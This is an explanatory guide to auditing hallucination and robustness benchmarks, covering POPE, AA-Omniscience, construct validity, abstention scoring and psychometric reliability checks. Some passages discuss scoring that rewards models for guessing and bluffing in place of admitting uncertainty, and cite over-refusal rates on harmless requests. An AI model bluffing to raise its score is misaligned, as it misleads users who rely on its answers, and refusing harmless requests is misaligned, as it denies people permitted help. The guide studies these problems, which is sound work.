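# How to judge whether a hallucination or robustness benchmark measures what it claims

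## What a benchmark score is and why it can mislead

An AI benchmark is a set of test questions or inputs together with a rule that turns a model's responses into a score, which developers use to compare models. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to land surveying, where a bench mark was a groove in a surface that held a levelling rod and served as the reference point for measuring heights. Unlike rulers and scales, most AI benchmarks put a number on an abstract property that has no agreed unit, as *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) points out. Examples include the tendency to invent facts and the ability to cope with altered inputs.

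In ordinary usage, a hallucination is a plausible but false statement. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* describes a chatbot that gave three different titles for one researcher's doctoral dissertation, all wrong. To measure hallucination, researchers also need a reference to check statements against. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) propose that a response contains a hallucination when at least one of its claims is false according to a stated reference, which may be a source document, an image or the world at large. In their example, a model reads that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, but when a user asks where Holmes lives, it answers that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher testing summaries would count this answer as a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one testing general knowledge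 would count it as correct.

Robustness is how well a model's performance holds up when the input changes in a way that shouldn't change the right answer, such as a rephrased question, a typing error or a blurred photograph. A robustness test therefore needs scores on both the ordinary and the altered inputs. A model that gets 40% right on both is robust in this sense but still poor. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring what Matters*, a review of 445 benchmarks, that language models react to small changes in wording.

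### One question, from the property to the published claim

A single test question is enough to show the steps from such a property to a published number. POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) tests vision-language models, which take a picture and a text as input and answer in text. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduced it, and researchers still use it in 2026. An item is one test question with whatever is needed to score the response. One POPE item consists of a photograph and the question "Is there a chair in the image?"

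POPE is meant to measure object hallucination, the tendency to describe objects that are not in the picture. Li and colleagues tested only whether objects are present and left their number, attributes and positions for later work. That is a reasonable choice, but it means POPE covers less than the word "hallucination" suggests. A model that calls a red chair blue has hallucinated in the ordinary sense, but that error does not lower its POPE score.

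A benchmark's items may test something different from the property it claims to measure. Users mostly want to know whether a model will put a non-existent chair into a description, but the item tests whether the model will say there is a chair when asked about one. Li and colleagues compared the yes-or-no answers of two models with the captions that the same models wrote. InstructBLIP answered "no" for 1,303 objects and mentioned none of them in its captions; MiniGPT-4 answered "no" for 1,445 and mentioned five. InstructBLIP answered "yes" for all 664 objects that did appear in its captions, and MiniGPT-4 did so for 961 of 1,034. This is good evidence, but it doesn't cover cases where a model answers "yes" about an absent chair that it would never have mentioned unprompted. The test counts those answers as hallucinations.

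A score also depends on which items the benchmark uses. For POPE, Li and colleagues took 500 photographs with more than three marked objects each and wrote six questions per photograph, half about objects that were present and half about objects that were absent. They picked the absent objects at random, from the most common objects in the collection ("popular"), or from objects that often occur with those in the picture ("adversarial"), as a keyboard does with a laptop. InstructBLIP scored 89.29 on the random questions, 83.45 on the popular ones and 78.45 on the adversarial ones. A POPE score is therefore incomplete without a note of how the absent objects were picked.

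The answer key is the list of answers that count as correct. For POPE it comes from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs in which human annotators marked the objects. If the annotators overlooked a chair in the background, a model that answers "yes" to a question about the chair is marked wrong. Li and colleagues also built a version that takes its objects from SEEM, an automatic segmentation tool. The same model, MiniGPT-4, scored 71.37 on the adversarial questions in the COCO version and 62.70 in the SEEM version. They attribute the gap to the finer detail of SEEM's output, which made the questions harder.

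Then the model responds, and its answer can depend on the exact wording of the question. A scorer, which may be a rule, a program, a person or another model, turns the response into a mark. POPE's scorer looks for the words "yes" and "no", but Li and colleagues concede that models occasionally answer without either. For example, "A wooden seat stands by the window" sensibly answers the question about the chair but contains neither word for the program to match.

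After the scorer comes the total. Li and colleagues chose the F1 score as their main measure. Write TP for the number of correct "yes" answers, FP for the number of times the model answers "yes" about an absent object, and FN for the number of times it answers "no" about a present one. Then

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

With 3,000 questions, half of them about objects that are present, a model that always answers "yes" has TP = 1,500, FP = 1,500 and FN = 0, so its F1 is 3,000/4,500, or 66.67%. A model that always answers "no" has TP = 0 and an F1 of zero. But by the definition of object hallucination, the second model never hallucinates, because it never says an absent object is present, while the first hallucinates every time it is asked about an absent object. F1 combines two errors, inventing objects and overlooking them, and a reader can't tell from the score alone how much each contributed.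 Accuracy would be 50% for both models.

The last link is the published claim. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a new training method raised accuracy on POPE's popular questions. It interprets this as fewer hallucinations and infers that the model is better at visual question answering in general. The training data included about 160,000 yes-or-no questions on COCO images, so part of the gain could come from practice with the format, although accuracy also rose when the researchers trained on a different dataset and only tested on POPE. The inference about visual question answering in general is weaker, because Li and colleagues had already found that models can rank differently on POPE and on open questions about pictures from another collection, A-OKVQA. MiniGPT-4 beat LLaVA, another vision-language model, by 72.47 to 66.64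 on POPE but lost by 38.69 to 50.51 on the open questions. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers often use benchmarks to justify claims far beyond the tasks the benchmarks were designed for.

### Tests of models and tests of detectors

Some hallucination benchmarks test detectors, which are methods for flagging hallucinated responses, rather than the models that write the responses. Each item in such a benchmark is a response, often with the question or source that led to it, and the answer key records whether the response contains a hallucination. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) uses POPE's questions this way and adds 9,000 similar samples from Pascal VOC, a collection of photographs with labels for 20 kinds of object. For text, *How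 Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) examines whether measures of a model's uncertainty correspond to its hallucinations. One of its datasets is RAGTruth, in which human annotators marked the hallucinated words in answers that models wrote from retrieved documents.

A high score on a hallucination-detection test means that the detector is good at identifying hallucinated responses. The model that produced those responses may still hallucinate half the time, and the test needs a fair number of hallucinations to measure whether the detector can find them. The same questions can be used to test either a detector or a model, so readers can't tell from the dataset's name alone which kind of result a paper reports.

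### A score can repeat and still be wrong

Reliability is the degree to which a benchmark gives the same result when nothing relevant has changed. Construct validity is the degree to which its score is evidence for the property its makers set out to measure. A benchmark can be reliable without having construct validity, and POPE's stability experiment contains an example.

Li and colleagues asked LLaVA POPE's question in four wordings, such as "Is there a..." and "Does the image contain a...", and the F1 scores ranged from 66.67 to 68.65. CHAIR, an older measure of the share of objects in a model's caption that are absent from the picture, ranged from 10.5% to 18.8% across four wordings of the caption request. Li and colleagues count POPE's narrower range as an advantage, and it is evidence that the score is reliable. But with the standard wording, LLaVA answered "yes" to between 95% and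 99% of the questions, depending on how the absent objects were chosen, and a model that always answers "yes" scores 66.67 under any wording. The score is stable because LLaVA answers "yes" almost every time however the question is worded, so it carries almost no information about what LLaVA detects in a picture.

A score that changes with irrelevant details is poor evidence for any stable property. Reliability is therefore necessary for validity but, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) puts it, insufficient.

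Psychologists faced this problem long before anyone tested a language model. Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what test makers should investigate before publishing a test. The main new term in its report was "construct validity", and *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) is the classic account of the idea. A construct is an attribute that we suppose people have and expect to affect their test performance, such as anxiety or reasoning skill. If an outside criterion adequately measures the construct, a tester can correlate test scores with it. Most constructs have no fully adequate criterion, so the tester has to build a case from many partial observations and rule out rival explanations of the score.

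One of Cronbach and Meehl's examples, a reasoning test called Interpretation of Data, resembles the LLaVA case. An analysis of the test's items showed that scores also depended heavily on a tendency to answer "probably true" rather than "certainly true", whatever the item was about. Cronbach and Meehl also warn against treating stability over time as good in itself, since whether a score should be stable depends on the theory of the attribute being measured.

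Cronbach and Meehl treated validity as a matter of degree, to be stated as definitely as the evidence allows. Suppose we define creativity as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. The square of the correlation gives the share of variation that the two tests have in common, so at least 16% of the reliable variation in the creativity scores has nothing to do with creativity as defined. The same question arises for language models because, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes, users care about what a system can do, and the benchmark only estimates it.

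Cronbach and Meehl also point out that if coaching improves a pupil's test-taking but not their schoolwork, the test has poor validity as a measure of intellectual functioning. The closest parallel in AI is contamination, which occurs when a model is trained on test items, close variants of them or their source material. Saturation is a separate problem that tends to develop as a benchmark ages. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines it as occurring when the best models score near a benchmark's ceiling and no longer differ by more than statistical noise.

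### What depends on the score

People choose models by their benchmark scores. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) show how this can go wrong in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, using SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers nearly all of them and gets more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often declines to answer and makes far fewer errors. But o4-mini scores slightly higher on plain accuracy, which gives no credit for declining, so a buyer who wants fewer false answers and chooses by accuracy picks the worse model. Developers also use scores to select training data, architectures and algorithms, so a measure that rewards guessing helps to produce models that guess.

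Benchmark results can also influence a whole field. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes a 1987 speech benchmark from the US defence research agency DARPA, on which the leading AI systems could not beat simple statistical methods. The result contributed to a long decline in interest and funding. In 2012, a neural network's victory on ImageNet, an image classification benchmark, helped reverse that decline.

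Safety decisions now also rely on benchmarks. Eriksson and colleagues explain that under the European Union's AI Act, benchmarks are meant to help show that high-risk systems meet accuracy and robustness requirements, and to help decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risks. It is not clear that benchmarks are ready for this role. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) cites a finding that one model's refusal rate varied from 13% to 58% across benchmarks for over-refusal, the rejection of harmless requests. A regulator who saw only the lower figure would reach a different conclusion about the model than one who saw only the higher. In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

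An audit of a benchmark starts by writing down the claim, because nobody can test whether a score supports an unstated claim. The auditor then does a quick calculation with four coefficients, which may reveal problems before anyone opens the data. The next step is to inspect the answer key and, in a robustness test, the method that produced the hard inputs. The auditor then looks for ways to pass without the ability and checks the scorer. Contamination comes later because it depends on each model's training as well as on the test, and it is followed by a look at newly generated items, a common remedy. If the score passes all these checks, the auditor still has to find out whether it measures anything beyond general capability and whether it can still separate the best models before deciding whether to repair, replace or retire the benchmark.

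## Writing down the claim before checking it

The claim "model A hallucinates less than model B" is too vague to check because it leaves out the models' settings, the definition of a hallucination, the kind of questions asked, and whether the models could search the web or decline to answer. A checkable version is a single sentence that the results could contradict. It specifies the models, the property being measured, the inputs, the conditions and the score's denominator.

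AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, is a good case to practise on. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 short questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. The models get no documents and no tools, and the instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident. A testable claim about two of Anthropic's models might then read:

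*On short, difficult factual questions from these six fields, without tools and under an instruction to abstain when unsure, Claude Fable 5.1 gives a wrong answer to a smaller share of all questions than Claude Fable 5.*

Each part of the sentence can now be checked against the test, starting with the model's name, which needs a qualification. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran Fable 5.1 with a fallback that passes safety-flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Opus 5, so the result is strictly for a system of several models. The fallback produced about 4% of the output across the company's main set of tests.

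The word "difficult" matters too. A program wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and Jackson and colleagues tested each one on models from many laboratories to make sure the final set was hard enough. An error rate on such questions is weak evidence of how often the same model misleads someone who asks an easy question, such as what the capital of Peru is. Jackson and colleagues warn that their grouping of models into more and less reliable ones may not hold for questions of another difficulty. Every question also has a short answer, such as a name, date or number, so the test doesn't measure how often a model invents details in a long report.

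If the published claim covers more than the benchmark's items test, the auditor narrows the claim or looks for further evidence. For example, Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, generally valid for grade-school maths, but ask for more clarity when people extend the interpretation to logical reasoning.

### Which answers count as hallucinations

The choice of reference matters for ordinary documents as well as for fiction like the Sherlock Holmes passage. *A Survey of Automatic Hallucination Evaluation on Natural Language Generation* (Qi, Gui and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a source document that gets the title of the album *1989* wrong, calling it "1988". A company summarizing its own contracts should probably prefer a model that repeats the source's "1988", while a student looking up a discography should probably prefer one that corrects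 it, so a single "hallucination score" can't serve both.

Some definitions cover both kinds of error and more. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) applies the word "hallucination" to content that is factually incorrect, logically contradictory or fabricated without reliable grounding. That scope is reasonable for a survey, but if a benchmark added up all three, nobody could interpret the total without the separate counts.

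A 2025 OpenAI paper by Adam Kalai and three co-authors treats hallucinations as plausible falsehoods and mentions a common alternative definition, content not grounded in the training data or the prompt. If a model repeats a popular misconception it learned in training, that is a hallucination under the first definition because it is false, but not under the second because it has a source in the training data. The paper also counts a wrong answer to "How many Ds are in DEEPSEEK?" as a hallucination. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, counts letters reliably. A benchmark full of such questions would mostly measure whether a model can count letters, even if it were called a hallucination benchmark.

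An error rate also depends on the unit being counted. A test can mark only the main answer, or it can check every statement in the response. OpenAI published rates per claim and per response for ChatGPT conversations with web browsing on. For its model o3, 12.7% of individual claims were incorrect, but 22.0% of responses contained at least one major incorrect claim. For GPT-4o the figures were 12.9% and 20.6%, so o3 did slightly better per claim but slightly worse per response. These gaps are small and may be noise, but people base rankings on gaps like them. Response length also matters, because a model that says more has more chances to get something wrong, and o3 made 7.7 correct claims per response against 6.8 for GPT-4o.

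### Abstentions and denominators

Abstention causes the most confusion, because a model that declines to answer is neither right nor wrong. AA-Omniscience has four marks. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the right answer is 24.8. "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted. Write c, p, i and a for the number of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted questions, and N for their total. Jackson and colleagues report three measures:

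accuracy = c / N

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / N

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the page for the current version, defines the hallucination rate as the proportion of incorrect answers among all responses that were not correct. Because the denominator leaves out correct answers, the rate is not the chance that a given answer is false.

One entry has 68.4% accuracy and a 70% hallucination rate. The model fails to answer 31.6% of the questions correctly, and it gives wrong answers to 70% of those, or about 22.1% of all questions. If it gave no partially correct answers, it answered 90.5% of the questions (68.4% + 22.1%), and about 24% of its answers were wrong. Partially correct answers would lower that last figure a little. Anyone who took the 70% for the share of answers that are false would overstate that share almost threefold.

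Claude Fable 5.1's results require no assumption about partial answers, because Artificial Analysis also reports that the model attempted 93.4% of questions. Its accuracy was 67.2% and its hallucination rate 72.6%. It therefore answered 23.8% of all questions wrong and 2.4% partially correctly, and left 6.6% unattempted. Of the questions it attempted, it got 25.5% wrong. The company's announcement describes the 72.6% as the share of non-correct questions that the model attempted. That can't be right, because partially correct answers are also attempts, and including them makes the share 26.2 / 32.8, or 80%, so the formula is more reliable than the announcement's description of it.

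The trial claim is false. Claude Fable 5 had 65.4% accuracy and a published rate of 63.6%, which means it answered 22.0% of all questions wrong. Its successor answered 23.8% wrong, an increase of less than two points, although the published rate rose by nine.

The point is clearer in a comparison with Claude 4.5 Haiku, an older and much less knowledgeable model. The first two rows below come from Jackson and colleagues and from Artificial Analysis, and the rest follow from the formulas.

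| Measure | Claude 4.5 Haiku | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, of all questions | 16% | 67% |
| Published hallucination rate | 26% | 73% |
| Wrong, of all questions | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong, of questions attempted | about 52% | 25.5% |

The 52% figure assumes that Haiku is the model with the lowest attempt rate in the paper, 42%. The next lowest was 65%, and if that were Haiku's rate, an implausible number of its answers would have to be partial. Haiku looks far safer on the published rate, yet its answers are about twice as likely to be false. The 26% does show that Haiku usually declines to answer when it doesn't have the right answer. This is useful, for instance, to a developer who wants the model to look things up when its memory fails, but it's a different claim. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model by its name, can have the third-lowest rate on the current leaderboard, 8%, because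 a model that knows very little can still keep its rate low by declining to answer.

The Omniscience Index is meant to combine knowledge and restraint in one number, but a model that declined every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models Jackson and colleagues tested. They acknowledge this weakness. The best score is now 67, so such a model would no longer rank near the top, but it would still beat any model that is wrong more often than right.

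There seems to be no neutral way to combine accuracy and hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% in the company's general Intelligence Index, and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. With these weights and the figures above, Fable 5 would score about 8.4 points out of 15 and Fable 5.1 about 8.1. Accuracy alone favours Fable 5.1, and the two models are level on the Omniscience Index. Which model ranks higher therefore depends on how much credit a refusal gets.

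### Whether scoring should reward a guess

"Why Language Models Hallucinate", by Kalai and co-authors for OpenAI, argues that most benchmarks score "I don't know" badly. Suppose a model's best guess has probability p of being right. If a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns nothing, guessing earns p on average and "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing is better however small p is. This is how o4-mini scored slightly higher than the more cautious GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA. The paper attributes the persistence of hallucinations to this incentive.

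"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten popular benchmarks, nine of which mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade responses on a scale, and the paper suggests that "I don't know" may still score below a fair answer that contains some made-up details. Several of the other nine also use language models as judges, which rewards guessing even more when the judge accepts an occasional bluff. The paper concludes that new hallucination tests won't solve the problem while the main benchmarks keep penalising uncertainty.

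Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question itself. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). The expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1, and one of 90% a penalty of 9. For 75% the formula gives 3, although the paper prints 2.

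The formula also shows a mismatch between AA-Omniscience's scoring and its instruction. The index deducts one point for a wrong answer, so answering raises the expected score whenever the model is more than 50% sure. But according to Jackson and colleagues, the model is told to answer only if confident, and most people would want to be more than 50% sure before calling themselves confident. A model that answers only when it is at least 90% sure follows the instruction more closely than an otherwise identical model with a 60% threshold, but it can expect a lower score.

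There are good objections to the argument, or at least to its reach, because wrong answers do more harm in some settings than in others. Artificial Analysis (2025) agrees that models should never make up facts, but observes that attempts that might fail are useful in other settings, such as coding new features. Kalai and co-authors want thresholds in SWE-bench, where models repair software and automatic tests check the result. If a programmer runs similar tests before accepting a repair, a failed attempt does very little harm, and a heavy penalty would discourage useful work.

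Choosing the threshold is also difficult. OpenAI's paper concedes that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, which varies with the application and the users, and accepts thresholds that may be somewhat arbitrary as long as the instructions state them. This seems fair, because one model can be the best at every stated threshold, while an unstated penalty forces developers to guess how cautious their model should be.

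There is less evidence about causes. The proof shows what an ideal test-taker would do, but it doesn't show how much of the hallucination in actual models comes from training towards benchmarks. Claude 4.5 Haiku was released when the same leaderboards were in use as for its rivals, and it still often declined to answer, so the incentive can evidently be overcome. Accuracy is a good measure of how much a model knows, but it doesn't measure how little the model invents. An auditor who has written the claim down will notice when accuracy is used for the second purpose.

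### What changes in a robustness test

"Robust" needs the same treatment because people use it for at least three properties, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others. POPE's question "Is there a chair in the image?" can illustrate all of them.

Stability under rewording means that the model gives the same answer to "Does the image contain a chair?" and to paraphrases of it. The tester keeps the picture and the correct answer fixed and averages the results over a list of paraphrases. Bean and colleagues recommend including such variations in a benchmark because human exams rarely repeat a question in different words, and so rarely test for sensitivity to wording.

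Stability under natural change concerns inputs that differ from the usual ones without anyone intending to cause errors, such as photographs taken in fog or in kitchens unlike those in the original collection. The correct answers may well change too, so the tester compares accuracy on two sets of items instead of two versions of one item. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so success on them wouldn't predict success with larger numbers, where language models struggle. The change can also be an unfamiliar twist on something familiar. OpenAI's paper suggests that "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" may be rare in training data and so may mislead some models.

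Resistance to deliberate attack concerns the worst case, in which an attacker searches for a change to the picture or the question that makes the model fail. A claim of resistance means little without a description of what the attacker was allowed to change and how hard they tried.

A model's average accuracy can be much higher than its worst-case accuracy. For example, a model tested on 100 questions with 20 wordings each might answer 19 of the 20 wordings correctly for every question. Its average accuracy is 95%, but its accuracy is zero if an attacker can choose the wording of each question. Both numbers are correct, so a developer could call the model robust by citing only the average.

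A robustness claim also depends on whether the drop in accuracy is measured in percentage points or as a share of the original score. A model that falls from 90% to 72% has lost 18 points, and one that falls from 50% to 40% has lost 10, but each has lost a fifth of its original score. A usable claim might be that the model's accuracy on the same photographs falls by no more than two percentage points when testers swap the standard question for any of ten listed paraphrases, so that a larger drop on any one of them would refute it.

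### How often makers state and defend their claims

Bean and colleagues have the broadest evidence on whether benchmark papers give auditors the information they need. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences, from 2018 or 2020 to 2024. They narrowed these to 2,189 with a keyword search, then to 522 with GPT-4o mini. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read these, kept 445 and coded each with a questionnaire on the property measured, the task, the scoring and the claims.

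By their count, 78.2% of the papers define the property they measure, but 47.8% of those definitions are contested, meaning the property has many possible definitions or no clear one. Only 53.4% of the papers present evidence that the benchmark is a valid measure. 16.0% use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so in most of these papers readers can't tell whether a difference between two models is real or due to chance.

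Some of these percentages rest on judgements about which reviewers often disagreed. Two reviewers separately coded a random sample of 46 papers, and Bean and colleagues report their agreement as a Brennan–Prediger kappa, which corrects for chance. Kappa is (P − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k), where P is the share of cases in which the reviewers agree and k is the number of possible answers, so 0 means agreement no better than random picks and 1 means perfect agreement. The average over 30 questions was .524, which they call moderate. But the 78.2% figure depends on whether a paper defines its property at all, and on that yes-or-no question the reviewers agreed in only 53.7% of cases (kappa .073), when random picks would give 50%. Agreement was also weak on whether a definition is contested (.317) and on whether the makers address validity (.305).

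These figures are rough indications. The low kappa is still informative, because if two experts reading the same paper can't agree on whether it contains a definition, any definition it does contain probably isn't much use. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, such as AA-Omniscience.

### The checklist as questions for an auditor

Bean and colleagues turn their findings into eight recommendations with a checklist. They wrote it mainly for people designing a new benchmark, but suggest that it can also serve to evaluate existing ones. Put as questions about somebody else's hallucination or robustness test, the recommendations come to this:

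1. What definition do the makers use, what does it leave out, and do they score its parts separately?
2. What else does a model need in order to score well, such as obeying an answer format or following long instructions, and did anyone test that skill alone?
3. From what range of possible items did the makers choose these, by what rule, and did they include reworded versions?
4. If they reused an older dataset or a human exam, which of its faults did they inherit, and how do the same models score on the old version and the new?
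5. Did they look for the items or their source material in training data, and did they keep some items private?
6. How many items are there, how uncertain is each score, and is the difference between two models larger than that uncertainty?
7. When models fail, do they fail by inventing things or by breaking under altered inputs, or for some unrelated reason?
8. Why should a good score here predict anything a user cares about, and how do the results compare with those of similar benchmarks?

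A missing answer doesn't prove that a benchmark is bad, but it shows the auditor which work the makers left undone. Bean and colleagues, for example, found no error analysis in GSM8K's original paper and still judged the benchmark generally valid for its purpose.

The sixth question, for example, takes a few minutes to answer for AA-Omniscience. Jackson and colleagues run each model through the questions only once, because scores hardly varied when they ran a sample of models ten times. Those repeated runs measure how much a score changes from run to run, but not how much it depends on which questions are in the set. The current version has 3,000 questions, and its leader, Claude Fable 5.2, gets 79% right and about 12% wrong, for an index of 67. If the questions are a random draw from a larger pool, the index has a 95% margin of error of about 2.4 points either way. The next two entries,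 the same model at lower effort settings, score 65 and 64. All three were given the same questions, so comparing them question by question could narrow the margin, but the leaderboard scores alone can't establish that the highest setting is better than the one below it.

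## A first check with four coefficients

After writing down the claim, an auditor can start with four coefficients that measure the quality of the benchmark rather than the models. They come from HQM (Hallucination benchmark Quality Measurement), a framework that Yan and colleagues published in 2024 and later revised. HQM adapts methods from psychometrics, the study of how well psychological tests measure people, and treats models as the test-takers.

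### The procedure

The auditor picks a set of models and takes four steps:

1. Run the benchmark on all the models, then run it again with a different random seed.
2. Reword the prompts so that they should measure the same thing, and run this parallel form on the same models.
3. Draw a sample of items and have people check that each question is clear and its answer correct.
4. Have people read the models' responses to a sample of items and mark the ones that contain a hallucination.

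Three of the resulting coefficients are Pearson correlations, in which every model contributes one pair of scores. If x is a model's score on one occasion, y its score on the other, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all models, then

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²).

The value is 1 when the pairs lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 when the two sets of scores have no linear relation. The four coefficients are

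test-retest reliability = r(first run, second run)

parallel-forms reliability = r(first run, reworded form)

content validity = sound items in the sample / all items in the sample

criterion validity = r(benchmark's scores, people's scores).

Rewording depends on the kind of test. Yan and colleagues negated yes-or-no questions, which reverses the correct answer. For example, "Is there a chair in the image?" becomes something like "Is there no chair in the image?" They shuffled the options of multiple-choice questions and replaced instructions for captions and open questions with synonymous ones.

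### Results for six benchmarks

Yan and colleagues applied HQM to six hallucination benchmarks, using 20 checkpoints (saved versions of models) from nine families of open vision-language models. They graded AMBER's yes-or-no and captioning parts separately. The table gives the coefficients from the first version of their work and the number of hallucination types, out of eight, that each benchmark covers. These types include errors of counting, action and spatial relation. The last row is HQH, their own benchmark.

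| Benchmark | Response | Test-retest | Parallel forms | Criterion | Types covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | yes or no | 0.9996 | 0.3563 | 0.9634 | 1 |
| AMBER-d | yes or no | 0.9986 | 0.3636 | 0.9321 | 3 |
| HallusionBench | yes or no | 0.9902 | 0.5092 | 0.9221 | 8 |
| AMBER-g | caption | 0.9378 | 0.5333 | 0.8774 | 1 |
| OpenCHAIR | caption | 0.9896 | 0.5510 | 0.6818 | 1 |
| MMHal | free answer | 0.8784 | 0.8412 | 0.4545 | 8 |
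| GAVIE | free answer | 0.8728 | 0.8157 | 0.3122 | 8 |
| HQH | free answer | 0.9962 | 0.9943 | 0.9347 | 8 |

The revised version adds content validity, which is 0.84 for POPE.

The retest values look very high by human standards. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) gives 0.70 to 0.90 as the usual range for established psychological tests, and 0.76 to 0.84 over eight weeks for a well-validated personality questionnaire. But mood and memory of the questions can affect people's answers on a retest, and neither applies to a model in separate conversations. When *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared repeated runs of a questionnaire, the lowest correlation was 0.965. A high retest value is therefore the minimum to expect. The lower values for MMHal and GAVIE point to a fault in the scorer. Both use a GPT model to grade responses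 on a scale, and according to Yan and colleagues, it can give similar responses different grades.

Even a reliability of 0.9996 leaves some noise, because 0.04% of the variance in the models' POPE accuracies is due to chance. Those accuracies have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, so the chance error in a single model's score has a standard deviation of about 0.2 points. The top three models scored 83.2%, 83.1% and 83.0%, so their order could easily change on the next run.

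An auditor can also get a high retest value by accident. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that some services cache their outputs, in which case the second run returns the first run's answers. It also recommends a retest even at temperature zero (temperature controls the randomness of a model's output), because rounding differences in the hardware and unannounced model updates can still change the answers.

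### Habitual answers and negated questions

POPE's parallel-forms coefficient is the worst in the table. Yan and colleagues attribute this to response bias, a tendency to answer "yes" or "no" regardless of the question. The figures for five of the models give this explanation some support.

| Model | Accuracy, standard | "Yes" answers, standard | Accuracy, negated | "Yes" answers, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
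| MiniGPT4-LLaMa-2 | 54.8% | 88.3% | 46.3% | 81.8% |
| MiniGPT4-Vicuna-7B | 54.8% | 20.2% | 49.7% | 18.4% |
| Qwen-VL-7B | 79.1% | 32.5% | 50.0% | 2.1% |
| InstructBLIP-Vicuna-7B | 83.1% | 47.9% | 36.8% | 49.9% |
| InstructBLIP-Flan-T5-XL | 82.1% | 43.9% | 81.2% | 59.6% |

(The first version of the study prints these figures under AMBER-d and AMBER-d's under POPE. It gives one third as POPE's correct share of "yes" answers, whereas *RePOPE* (2025), which relabels the benchmark, and *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026) both describe an even split. The correlation between the columns headed AMBER-d is also 0.356, which is POPE's coefficient.)

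On both the standard and the negated questions, one of the two MiniGPT4 models mostly answers "yes" and the other mostly answers "no". Qwen-VL-7B leans towards "no" on the standard questions and answers "no" to almost all the negated ones, so its accuracy falls from 0.791 to 0.500, which is chance level.

A model that always answers "no" gets 67% on AMBER-d's standard questions, because "yes" is the right answer to a third of them, and 33% on the negated ones. The same model gets 50% on both forms of POPE, where the right answers are split evenly between "yes" and "no".

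Habit can't fully explain POPE's 0.3563, because a fixed answer can't push accuracy below 50% on a balanced test, and InstructBLIP-Vicuna-7B scored 36.8%. Its accuracy and share of "yes" answers imply that it answered "yes" to about 63% of the negated questions about objects that were present, where "no" was correct, and to only 37% of those about absent objects, where "yes" was correct. It evidently still detected many of the objects but answered as though the negation weren't there. InstructBLIP-Flan-T5-XL, the same system with a different language model, lost less than one point.

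The negated form therefore also tests whether a model understands negation, but a parallel form shouldn't test a skill that the original doesn't. Of the 19 checkpoints with POPE scores, five stayed within five points of their original accuracy and the other 14 scored 57% or less. Some of those 14 were already near chance on the original questions, but others, such as MiniGPT-v2, dropped from about 80% to below 40%. Answers to negated questions are also ambiguous in English. "No" in reply to "Is there no chair in the image?" can mean that there is no chair, and a program that matches words would then mark a correct observation as an error.

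None of this clears POPE, since a test of object hallucination that depends on a particular phrasing is still fragile. But the coefficient overstates how much an ordinary paraphrase would change the ranking. To measure that, an auditor needs wordings that keep the right answer the same. *NoLan* (2026) includes results for one such wording, "Is a object present in the image?" LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 64.9% on it, against 81.5% on the standard question in Yan and colleagues' study. Other differences between the two set-ups probably account for much of this gap, because the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B scored 63.8% in *NoLan* but 80.2% in Yan and colleagues' study, even with the negated question.

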